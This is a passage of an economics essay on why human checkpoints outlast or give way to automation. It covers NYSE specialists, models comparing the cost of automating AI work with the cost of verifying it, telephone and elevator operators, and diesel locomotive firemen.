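New entrants have a further advantage because they never installed the checkpoint and so pay no removal cost. At a 1% error rate, an established firm with a removal cost of $10 million will keep its reviewer, since removal would save it only $7 million. An entrant saves $0.70 an item from its first day. As customers move to the entrant, people check a smaller share of the industry's items, even though no firm has removed a reviewer.

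### The stock exchange's specialists

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a dealer called a specialist ran the auction for each stock. Until the exchange automated trading, the specialist was in the loop because he or she had to execute every trade by hand (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*). The job was largely production, since trading would have stopped without it, but it also let specialists step in as buyers or sellers at the moment of sale.

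The exchange began to take small orders electronically in 1976 and introduced automatic execution in 2000. It limited this service to orders of up to 1,099 shares and restricted repeat orders from the same owner within 30 seconds. By late 2005 automatic execution handled only 11.4% of the exchange's business, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

The cost of delay grew with the number of orders. According to a Markets Media retrospective told from the exchange's side, an investor who wanted 100 shares at the advertised price gained nothing from an auction. The exchange's managers concluded that a bigger floor wouldn't be cost-effective and that no clerk could type 20 keystrokes a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission added to the pressure to automate by adopting a rule that stopped other markets from ignoring an exchange's better price, but only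 if that exchange executed orders automatically.

Removing the manual step was expensive. The exchange's replacement, the Hybrid Market, took more than two years and many regulatory filings. WatersTechnology's *Relevance Dogs NYSE Hybrid Market* reported 250 software releases, 60 systems upgrades and a million lines of code, and raised the question of whether the result would still matter by the time it was ready.

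The NYSE's newer competitors had no trading floor to remove. In 2009 the NYSE handled a third of US trades, down from more than three-quarters four years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* gives a lower figure, 25% by mid-2008, but counts only trades in stocks listed on the exchange. On either count, the exchange lost most of its business to markets that matched orders electronically. The new rule and the human step both contributed to that loss, but these figures don't show how much each mattered.

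Between October 2006 and January 2007 the exchange raised the limit on automatic orders to a million shares. It kept people for the opening and closing auctions, and for moments when a price moved so fast that the system switched back to a manual auction. At first, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time. Floor traders' share of the exchange's volume fell from above 50% in early 1999 to below 10% by mid-2007. In October 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with "designated market makers", a change from a human checkpoint on each trade to a duty to keep offering prices. Euromoney's *Exchanges* describes these market makers as firms that must quote prices and receive trading rewards for doing so, with membership open to newcomers.

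Hendershott and Moulton used the change to test whether the floor had still been useful. They compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar stocks on Nasdaq, an all-electronic rival. In *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), they reported that the time to execute an order at the market price fell from 10 seconds to less than one. The spread, the gap between the buying and selling price, widened because traders ran a greater risk of dealing with someone better informed. Investors therefore paid more to trade immediately. The 2007 draft had also found more short-lived price swings, but in the published version they concluded that prices became less noisy and more efficient.

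The pandemic provided another test when the exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, found that spreads and pricing errors rose compared with those of similar stocks. The UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%. But Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the quality of the closing auction improved while the floor was shut. Floor brokers normally had almost exclusive access to that auction in its last ten minutes, and the later version of *Vestigial Tails?* links late orders to price changes that soon reverse. Both findings can be right, since floor brokers may help by passing on information during the day but do harm through their privileged access at the close.

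The exchange said its floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day. Yet closing the floor did not significantly reduce the exchange's market share, according to *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, a May 2020 report reposted by Lincoln Daily News. Customers may have stayed because they expected the floor to reopen. Still, if investors valued the floor, it brought the exchange little extra business. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* reports that the number of floor brokers had already fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred.

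### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same kind of reasoning to a whole economy. They expect firms to deploy more and more AI work that nobody has checked. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

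*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w t*/*S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time before an error would reveal itself, and *S* is the expert's experience. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. Verifying work whose errors appear within six minutes costs $1, while verifying work whose errors take 1,000 hours to appear costs $10,000. More experience lowers the cost unless wages rise faster than experience does. Catalini and colleagues also expect automation to leave fewer people with the experience that checking requires.

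A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than the human wage. It verifies the output when verification costs less than its verification budget *B*, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two choices produce four zones.

| | Verification costs less than *B* | Verification costs more than *B* |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
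| **Machine dearer than a person** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm gains by deploying the machine without checking it. The removal example falls in this zone at a 1% error rate. The firm would pay at most $1.80 for a check that costs $2.50, although the check is worth $6 to society.

Other people bear the resulting harm, which Catalini and colleagues call a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad output looks like good output until it fails. They calculate the harm as (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*<sub>v</sub>)*L*<sub>a</sub>, where *L*<sub>a</sub> is the amount of AI work, *s*<sub>v</sub> is the share that people can affordably verify, and *τ* measures how closely the AI follows human intentions, with 1 meaning perfectly. If AI does 1,000 units of work, people verify 600 of them and *τ* is 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. If AI work doubles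 while *τ* stays at 0.9 and people still verify only 600 units, the harm more than triples to 0.1 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 140 units.

They cite the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a small precursor. Trading algorithms reacted to a large sell order, and buyers vanished from the US stock market within minutes. The Los Angeles Times reported that regulators suspected the fast new trading venues were partly to blame. If the regulators were right, investors everywhere shared a loss that no single venue had reason to prevent.

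### Testing the model

Catalini and colleagues present a theory but do not estimate how large the zones are. Several of the theory's assumptions make the outlook seem worse than it may be.

In the model, unverified work has no productive value. But at an error rate of 0.2%, 998 of every 1,000 unchecked items are correct, and in the removal example society would be better off without the reviewer. The task would still fall in the model's runaway risk zone, because the check costs more than the firm would pay. The firm won't check a task in that zone, but the task may not be worth checking.

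The verification formula also counts as a cost all the time it takes for an error to surface, on the grounds that the checker remains responsible until then. That is reasonable for a venture capitalist whose own money is at stake, but less convincing for a salaried reviewer who reads a loan file for ten minutes and moves on to the next.

The cost of checking varies by task and could fall, although MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) calls human checking time "fixed by biology". Catalini and colleagues describe "easy verification", where an answer is much easier to check than to find, as in mathematical proofs and protein folding. They also expect better monitoring tools to reveal errors sooner, which would lower *t*. The model's prediction is therefore strongest for work such as corporate strategy, whose failures may take years to appear.

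The cheapest way to close the gap would be to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues think this creates false confidence, because a checker built like the machine it checks will share its blind spots. They represent this with a penalty that makes the AI drift from human intentions much faster when another AI verifies it. They assume this penalty rather than measure it, and it depends on the two systems being similar, so it applies less to a checker that works differently, such as a software test.

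The removal example shows how much shared blind spots would matter. At a 1% error rate, the human check gives society a net benefit of $3.50 an item. An AI checker that costs one cent an item and causes no delay would match that if it caught just over 35% of errors, compared with the human's 60%. If shared blind spots meant that it caught only 20%, its net benefit would fall to $1.99. Society would then benefit from having both checks, provided the human still caught 60% of the errors the AI missed. The firm would keep only the AI, because the human check would cost it $2.50 an item and save it $1.44.

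An AI checker can be much worse than a person and still be worth having, but the firm needs to know how much worse. It could measure the checker's catch rate by planting known errors, a method the EDPS recommends for testing human reviewers.

### Making the firm pay for errors

Liability raises *s*, the share of the damage that the firm bears. At a 1% error rate, raising that share from 30% to about 42% would make the firm keep its reviewer. At 0.2%, even full liability would not, because the check is worth only $1.20, less than it costs. Liability can therefore protect useful checkpoints without preserving legacy roles, whereas a law that requires a reviewer protects both.

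In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm spends more on verification as its liability rises, and almost nothing when liability is close to zero. They also point out that one firm's checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use, so each firm has a reason to leave the effort to the rest. Liability is weakest where harm is delayed or spread thinly, because victims may not know whom to sue or may lose too little to make suing worthwhile. A firm also has less reason to prevent a disaster if it could not afford to pay for the damage.

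Insurance can help with large losses. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to compete by guaranteeing results and covering the cost of failures, which would reward those that can verify work cheaply. This works only if the premium depends on how well the firm checks its work. If an insurer charges every firm the same premium, it covers the loss but leaves the firm with less reason to keep a reviewer.

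Customers may also pay extra for assurance that work was checked. At a 1% error rate, an extra $0.70 an item would cover the firm's loss from keeping its reviewer. Catalini and colleagues predict such a premium for output with a trustworthy record of who or what produced it. But they warn that buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will choose the cheaper product, and careful firms will lose business. A label that says a human approved something doesn't help buyers tell the difference if the approval took 1.2 seconds.

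### When the remaining task becomes more valuable

Automation can also raise the value of the work it leaves to people. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, every task in production has to go well, and doing one badly lowers the value of the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model in *O-Ring Automation* to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks.

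Suppose a product would be worth $1,000 if perfect, and its actual value is $1,000 multiplied by the quality of each of ten tasks, all done at 90%. Raising one task from 90% to 95% adds about $19 to the product's value. If machines first raise the other nine tasks to 99%, the same improvement adds about $46. The worker also has more time for the remaining task and may do it better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can put more care into strategy.

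This argument supports keeping a human checkpoint only if the person adds something the machine doesn't. A reviewer who only catches the machine's mistakes becomes less valuable as those mistakes become rarer. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, each error would have to do five times as much damage for the check to stay as valuable. A lawyer who decides what a client really needs is in a stronger position. Gans also cautions that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

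A firm may automate a step that a person does better when AI does the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several in a row before a person checks the final output. If a person does a step in the middle, someone must check the AI's work at one more point.

An AI might succeed 90% of the time on the first and last of three steps but only 50% of the time on the middle one. If each verification costs $2 and the firm reruns the AI until its output passes, the middle step alone costs $4 with AI, since it takes two attempts on average, and $3 with a person. But using the person also means verifying the first and last steps separately, which brings the average total to $7.44. The AI gets through all three steps successfully only 40.5% of the time, yet letting it run them together costs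 just $4.94 on average because the firm verifies only one output per attempt.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on which tasks people use Anthropic's AI for. They found that AI-performed steps tend to sit next to each other, and that AI is more likely to perform a given type of step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring steps. This fits the model, but it shows only where people use AI, not whether any firm removed a reviewer to lengthen a chain. For one of their two datasets, they had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, though they got similar results from business processes that practitioners had ordered.

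In both models, automation comes in jumps. Small improvements in AI may change nothing for a long time, until one makes a much longer chain worthwhile. A firm could therefore keep several human checkpoints through years of steady technical progress and then remove them all in a single redesign.

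## Why did telephone and elevator operators outlast the machines that could replace them?

In 1889, Almon Strowger devised a mechanical switch that could connect telephone calls. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It did not replace its last local operators until June 1978, when it converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island. Push-button elevators are about as old as Strowger's switch, yet New York still had tens of thousands of elevator operators in 1950.

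Both jobs were mainly production, although elevator operators also guarded their passengers' safety.

### What depended on the telephone operator

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) argues that AT&T was slow to replace telephone operators because it had built the rest of its business around them. This explanation doesn't depend on laws or unions.

When a caller lifted the handset, a light came on at the switchboard and an "A" operator asked for the number. She usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At peak times an "A" operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, while colleagues looked up numbers, dealt with wrong numbers and set up long-distance connections. In 1920 operators made up 65% of the telephone workers whose occupation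 the census recorded.

A machine that only connected calls would have left much of this work undone, so AT&T had to redesign other parts of the service.

| Part of the service | With operators | What AT&T had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers | Callers spoke an exchange's name and four digits | New numbers and directories, and letters on the dial |
| Equipment | Handsets had no dial, and exchanges had switchboards | New handsets, rewired exchanges and sometimes new buildings |
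| Billing and help | The "A" operator timed calls and assisted callers | New methods for monitoring calls, giving information and handling emergencies |
| Staff | Operators and their supervisors | Maintenance workers, and temporary operators until the changeover |
| Prices | Costs consisted largely of wages | New accounts, and regulators' approval for new rates |
| Customers | They asked for a number | Lessons in dialling, through demonstrations, newspapers, radio and cinemas |

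Even a small detail like telephone numbering could hold up the change to dial service. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but a rotary dial could transmit only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial a three-character prefix for the exchange and then the subscriber's four digits. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this solution. AT&T also needed special switchboards to pass calls between converted and unconverted exchanges.

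This is an example of what David calls technical interrelatedness, but within a single firm. AT&T even made its own equipment, so it didn't have to persuade a supplier to cooperate.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why replacing only the operator might not pay. In the model, every activity in the firm includes one common task, such as connecting calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each activity has a basic cost of $1 a unit. A machine saves 10 cents on each task it takes over, and the firm saves 15 cents when the activity and the connecting of calls are both manual or both automatic.

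When everything is manual, each activity costs 85 cents. If the firm automates only the connecting of calls, it saves 10 cents from the machine but loses the 15 cents from matching methods, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 65 cents, but a firm with ten activities must then pay for eleven conversions instead of one. The firm may therefore reasonably keep the operator even though the machine does the operator's task more cheaply.

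### Large cities first

Feigenbaum and Gross had no complete list of AT&T's conversions, so they reviewed more than 26,000 pages of old newspapers and added the company's list for large cities. They identified 688 cities where at least one exchange had switched to dial by April 1940. They combined the conversion dates with individual census records from 1910 to 1940.

The study focused on cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, which usually converted all at once. It compared the change in each city's telephone workforce after conversion with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted, a method known as difference-in-differences. The study reports that the number of operators fell by nearly 50%, but its coefficient, −0.443 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to about 36%. The numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose. The remaining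 operators were on average about a year and a half older, probably because the calls left to them were harder.

These results confirm that AT&T reorganised its work when the machines arrived. They don't show how much of the delay came from the need to reorganise, because the early machines also weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it brought neither real savings nor better service. The machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to install them in large cities with several exchanges, and its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

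The next sixty years are easier to explain by the size of the networks. A network of *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 telephones has 499,500, while a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. City operators had to learn more exchange names, reach more switchboard positions and pass more calls between exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore model the machine's savings as growing with the square of the network's size, so in their model a network ten times as large saves a hundred times as much.

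Larger cities generally converted to dial first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Across AT&T's system, the share of telephones on dial rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940. The Depression and wartime copper shortages each slowed the programme for a few years. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it converted. If a few operators could serve a small town more cheaply than a machine, there was still an economic reason to employ them.

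*Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives more weight to wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert earlier. Both can be right, because a national rise in wages could explain why AT&T started converting in 1919 without explaining which cities it converted first.

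Regulation and monopoly are less convincing explanations. Regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which gave the company a reason to buy equipment, because it could then ask for higher rates. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912 and closed their last manual ones in 1976 and 1991, respectively. American operators' unions opposed AT&T in congressional hearings, but by then most of its telephones already had dial service.

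AT&T also did not have to compensate the women it displaced for all the harm they suffered. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that a decade later these women were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Young women who entered the labour market after automation found other jobs.

### Why small companies moved first

The first automatic exchange in commercial use, which did not belong to AT&T, opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market, and by 1907 they held about half of it. Price reports that around 300,000 subscribers, a few percent of the national total, had automatic service in 1910. They were customers of the independents, mostly in small towns and the countryside. This looks like the opposite of the pattern Feigenbaum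 and Gross found.

Independent telephone companies adopted automatic switching before AT&T partly because many of them were new and had no manual system to replace. A company opening its first exchange could order dial telephones and print a directory to suit them, whereas AT&T had to convert a working system. Small exchanges also had trouble providing manual service around the clock, because a night operator might have almost nothing to do. Automatic switches could handle calls at night without an operator, a benefit that a formula based on the number of connections leaves out.

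The cost of the machines mattered too. Milton Mueller, a communications scholar whom Price interviewed, says early automatic equipment became more expensive per customer as a network grew. Feigenbaum and Gross say operators did too, so the choice depended on the difference between the two costs. Early switches worked best within a single exchange. By 1917 AT&T had equipment that could link many exchanges, and operators had become most expensive in large cities. Small networks were therefore the first to adopt the early machines, and large cities took the lead once AT&T began its own programme with better ones.

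AT&T probably had reasons beyond technical limits for waiting to automate, since its engineers had studied independent companies' automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and Grand Rapids in 1904. AT&T's local companies sold the telephone as a personal service. Operators knew their regular customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police or a doctor. The independents advertised privacy and freedom from operators' mistakes. According to Price, AT&T's companies in those years used automatic equipment only as a stopgap, in markets still too small to justify an operator.

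AT&T didn't have to follow when the independents automated first, because it controlled the long-distance lines, refused to connect many rivals to them, and bought out others. A telephone customer who moved to an automatic independent might lose the ability to call another city, whereas investors could easily leave the New York Stock Exchange for an electronic rival.

### Elevators before 1950

Inventors began patenting push-button elevator controls in 1886. One of them, Cyprien Mailloux, designed his system in the 1890s for "unskilled persons", especially in private houses, according to the historian Lee Gray in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. These cars answered one call at a time. Passengers opened and closed the doors by hand, and the car stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. That was good enough for a house or a small apartment building,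 but in a busy office one rider would have kept everyone else waiting.

In 1925 three engineers at Otis, the leading elevator manufacturer, filed patents for what became known as collective control, in which a car registered all the calls and stopped in turn for everyone going the same way. Otis sold one version with an operator and one without. An Otis employee estimated in 1927 that an apartment building with two elevators running day and night needed four operators, costing a total of about $4,000 a year. Some buildings compromised with "dual control", in which, as Gray explains, an operator drove at rush hour and passengers used the buttons for the rest of the day.

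Large offices kept their elevator operators because somebody had to coordinate the cars. A person called a starter stood in the lobby and signalled to each operator when to leave. Gray told Goldstein (2024), in *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior*, that this traffic control is why operators stayed until the 1950s, even in cars with push buttons. Automatic dispatching then took over the starter's work. As at AT&T, the operator was one part of a system, and the building had to replace the system before it could do without the operator.

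Otis introduced automatic doors in 1948 and installed the first operatorless elevator in 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, according to Nichols in *The Evolution of Elevators*. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) records that an office building in New Orleans followed within months. Otis said its electronic system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that the system cost 2½% more to install than operator-run cars. The owner of a new building could therefore avoid paying operators for little extra money, but the owner of an old building had to replace working equipment to do the same.

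Some people in the industry still doubted operatorless elevators. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a patent application that Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, filed in May 1950. Shirley thought operatorless cars were impractical in offices with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operators to a console on the ground floor, where they would watch each car by television and press the buttons for its passengers.

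### Did the 1945 strike cause the change?

According to a popular story, a strike brought about the switch to driverless elevators. Henn (2015) says in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a report for NPR, that riders hated these elevators when they appeared in 1900, and that a 1945 strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. Building owners "demanded a change", and manufacturers set out to win over the public. Gizmodo has repeated the story, writing that "everything changed" in 1945.

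The strike was certainly large. *Our History*, by the operators' union 32BJ SEIU, also reports that it kept about 1.5 million people from work and lasted six days. The Evening Post's *Lift Strike Ends* (1945) reported that the strikers and the owners then agreed to arbitration. The tax figure is harder to believe, because it comes to about $67 for each absent worker, more than a typical week's pay at the time.

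The best test of the story is an earlier strike, in March 1936, when New York's elevator operators stopped work for a fortnight, more than twice as long as in 1945. The Otago Daily Times reported that over 10,000 strikers then returned to 2,500 buildings. Owners had much the same reason to get rid of operators in 1936 as in 1945, but they had no automatic system that could run the elevators in a busy office building. When Otis began selling one in 1950, the first buyers were in Dallas and New Orleans, which the 1945 strike had not affected. New York still had 35,000 operators that year, by a union leader's count.

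The strike may still have made New York's owners more eager to automate. To show that it did, a historian would need order books or letters showing that owners there automated sooner than owners elsewhere and cited the strike as a reason. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, links it instead to the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted sympathy strikes and other forms of union solidarity.

### Fear, building codes and wages

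There is stronger evidence that passengers' fear kept elevator operators in their jobs. When Lever House opened in New York in the early 1950s with fully automatic elevators, some visitors stepped in, saw no operator and stepped out. Public distrust alone kept operators in big new buildings whose elevators could run without them. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* report that most elevators in such buildings were designed to be automatic, but that owners would keep operators in them until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing".

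Manufacturers looked for ways to reassure passengers without an operator. In 1954 Westinghouse introduced a recorded "Phantom Voice" that asked passengers to press a button and told them what to do if the car stopped. Otis followed with "Elevoice" in 1955. Advertisements showed children and grandmothers riding alone. Henn also credits a red stop button with easing passengers' fears, but Otis's operatorless design of 1925 already had a safety switch for passengers.

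Gray told Goldstein that people adapted "pretty quickly". If so, fear explains perhaps a few years' delay in the 1950s. For most of the half-century after 1900, the machines couldn't have handled a large office's traffic, so fear can't explain that whole period, as Henn's version suggests it does.

Building codes probably mattered less, although the surviving texts were written after the events. One local ordinance on eCode360 requires a competent operator in every passenger elevator but exempts fully automatic ones. The New York Code's *Elevator In Readiness* (2006) requires tall buildings to always have someone present who can operate an elevator for the fire department, with an exception for some automatic elevators in buildings of up to 150 feet. Under a rule like that, a building with twenty elevators would need to keep only one attendant.

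Wages gave owners a steady reason to convert once the technology worked. Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports union leader Thomas Shortman's claim that the number of operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. These are round numbers from an interested party, but rounding can't explain a fall of about 70% in thirteen years. The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and dismiss 65 of its 100 operators. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed. The Otis estimate of 1927 had put the cost of an operator at about $1,000, and prices had risen by much less than sixfold since then.

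The occupation of elevator operator then all but vanished. It is the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census that automation has eliminated, according to research by the economist James Bessen reported in Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*.

### The part of the job that was oversight

Elevator World describes the safety controls that Otis designed in 1925 for operators in large buildings. One switch cut the power and applied the brakes. Another, behind breakable glass, let the car run with its doors open if a fire had damaged them. Operators also judged when a car was full and when it was safe to close the doors.

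Engineers automated these duties one at a time, with load sensors, doors that responded to a touch on their rubber edges, and a line to an engineer. *Section 27-982* of the New York City Administrative Code still requires emergency signalling equipment in any car that runs without an operator. Charles Lerch, an elevator consultant, wrote in a 1953 patent application that automatic cars were "substantially safer" because their doors and levelling no longer depended on human judgement. Lerch was trying to sell inventions for such cars, but his argument is plausible because operators sometimes made mistakes when they worked the doors and levelled the car by hand.

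Operators had also served as witnesses, and none of these devices filled that role. By 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty car and waited until half a dozen other people were inside. The police had no figures showing that crime had risen with automatic elevators, but some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars and had a doorman watch the screens in the lobby, instead of putting an operator in each car. The doorman at 166 East 61st Street told a reporter that he had recently spotted a stranger this way and thrown him out.

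## Why did firemen stay on diesel locomotives until the 1980s?

By the time elevator operators left, engineers had built devices to do most of their safety work. On the railroads, the diesel engine ended the fireman's main production task, but no machine performed his work as a lookout. Railroads and unions argued over the value of that work from the 1930s to 1985, and at least five presidents appointed panels to settle the dispute.

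### From the fire to the window

On a steam locomotive, the engineer drove from the right side of the cab while the fireman tended the boiler fire. The fireman also watched the track and signals from the left-hand window, as federal judge Holtzoff explained in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q. R.* (1964). A fireman who shovelled coal by hand looked out between shovelfuls, but one whose engine burned oil or had a mechanical stoker mainly adjusted valves and could look out far more.

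A diesel has no fire, but its engine room, behind the cab, needed some attention on the road. When diesels began to pull passenger trains in about 1935, some railroads planned to run them with an engineer and no fireman, and to put mechanics called maintainers in the engine room. Several early trains covered considerable mileage this way. Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949) describes their safety and punctuality as quite satisfactory. (An emergency board is a panel that the president appoints to investigate a railroad labour dispute. Its recommendations don't bind either side.)

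In February 1937, before diesels had spread, the firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, signed the National Diesel Agreement with most of the country's railroads. The agreement required a fireman on main-line diesel passenger trains and on any diesel with more than 90,000 pounds of weight on its driving wheels. The union's president told local leaders that this meant hiring only about 230 men immediately, and that protecting jobs on future locomotives mattered more.

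The railroads gave up little when they agreed in 1937 to keep firemen on diesels. According to figures they later gave to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), the major railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives that year. Six of the nine railroads on their negotiating committee owned no diesels.

The fireman's new job changed twice, which makes it a clear case of conversion. The first diesel contracts, in 1935 and 1936, made firemen responsible for motors, generators, heating and lighting. In 1943 an emergency board concluded that on fast main-line passenger trains the fireman had to stay in the cab whenever the train was moving, and the next contracts included that rule. Meanwhile, manufacturers automated more of the engine room, so it needed fewer visits. By 1963 the fireman on a freight diesel mainly kept lookout on the left side, passed signals to the engineer, and dealt with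 faults in the locomotive.

### What was a second pair of eyes worth?

In 1949 the union asked for a second fireman on most diesels outside the yards, so that one could keep lookout at the window while the other tended the engines. Although nobody was then proposing to remove the first fireman, the hearings on this request produced the most detailed evidence on the value of a lookout.

The union argued that trains had become faster, heavier and more closely spaced, that an engineer might suddenly collapse, and that a man in the engine room could deal with fires and explosions. The railroads replied that diesels had a better safety record than steam engines. The view from the cab was also much better. On most freight trains, a brakeman, who helped to handle the cars, already rode in the cab and could watch while the fireman was away. Emergency Board No. 70 found that speeds had only returned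 to about their pre-war level, with freight trains averaging 16.1 miles an hour in 1948.

The board then examined federal accident reports covering about 14 years of diesel operation. Of these, 96 concerned collisions, derailments and accidents at road crossings, and the fireman had been in the cab for 77 of them. The board rejected the proposal to keep a fireman there at all times, concluding that it would improve safety very slightly while almost doubling the number of firemen's jobs on diesels. The railroads put the cost at more than $40 million a year.

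Firemen were in the cab for 77 of the 96 accidents, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how much time they normally spent there. Each side's estimate of that time helped the other side's case on safety. Union witnesses said firemen were in the engine room for about 30% of the running time. If their absence had made no difference to safety, about 29 of the accidents should have happened while they were away. Only 19 did, which suggests that trains were no less safe without them. But railroad witnesses said that firemen spent substantially less time in the engine room. If the true share was 10%, only about 10 accidents should have happened in their absence, and 19 would be worrying. Firemen may also have chosen quiet stretches of track for their patrols.

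A few individual accidents were more revealing. In June 1945 a freight train ran into another inside yard limits while its fireman was inspecting the motor. Federal investigators thought he would probably have seen the train ahead in time if his orders had put keeping a lookout before inspecting the motor. The board doubted that the case supported the union, because a rule already required him to give the lookout priority within yard limits. But it accepted that firemen had doubtless often helped to avert accidents, and that nobody had recorded those occasions.

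### How the rule outlasted steam

In May 1950 the union struck selected railroads for six days to demand a second fireman. The strike failed, but the agreement that followed extended the original rule. Light yard engines had been allowed to run without a fireman since 1937, and the agreement limited that exemption to engines already in service by 1 June 1950.

In 1956 the railroads made their first concerted attempt to end the requirement for firemen in freight and yard service, but they withdrew the proposal and accepted a three-year moratorium on such changes. On 2 November 1959, when diesels had almost completely replaced steam, they served formal notices proposing to eliminate firemen from this work. They proposed no such change for passenger trains, where the fireman was the only person in the cab besides the engineer.

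The rule stayed in force after the railroads served notice, because the Railway Labor Act preserves existing work rules during a long series of negotiations and mediation. Either side could then act alone, but a national strike would have stopped traffic on 92% of the country's railroad mileage, according to Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), and no government was likely to allow that for long. The railroads could therefore be unable to make the change even when they wanted it and had the equipment for it.

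In November 1960 President Eisenhower set up a Presidential Railroad Commission with members from the railroads, the unions and the public. It studied the work rules for 13 months and held 96 days of hearings. Its report of February 1962 found that thousands of firemen were "not essential to the safety or efficiency" of the railroads. The commission gave weight to the findings of a Canadian Royal Commission, which had reached the same conclusion about freight and yard diesels. Canadian railroads and the firemen's union had since agreed to run these locomotives without firemen. The American unions rejected the report.

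By May 1963 the railroads and the union were closer than their public positions implied. Emergency Board No. 154 noted that the railroads said others in the cab could do most of the fireman's work on freight diesels, not that the work was unnecessary. The union had implied that a significant number of firemen's jobs could be cut on daytime yard engines and branch lines.

### Arbitration Award 282

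With a strike imminent, Congress passed Public Law 88-108 on 28 August 1963. It banned the strike and sent the dispute to an arbitration board with two railroad members, two union members and three neutral ones. Time called this the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime. On 26 November the board issued Award 282, over the dissent of both union members. Under the award, railroads could eliminate firemen from 90% of freight and yard crews, and the union could choose which 10% would keep them on grounds of safety or workload.

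The board reasoned that a fireman was unnecessary on a freight train because a brakeman usually rode in the cab. Its award did not endorse the popular charge of "featherbedding", which means requiring an employer to pay for work it doesn't need. The board found no evidence that firemen were "being paid to do nothing", as Emergency Board No. 177 (1970) later quoted.

What happened to each fireman depended on how long he had worked and how regularly.

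| Fireman's record | Treatment under the award |
|---|---|
| Two years' service or less | Immediate dismissal with severance pay |
| More than two years, but no work in the past two | Dismissal without severance pay |
| More than two years, but only part-time earnings | A choice between severance pay and staying available for jobs that railroads still had to fill |
| Two to ten years | A fireman's job until the railroad offered a comparable one, with earnings guaranteed for five years after the move |
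| More than ten years | A fireman's job until retirement or resignation |

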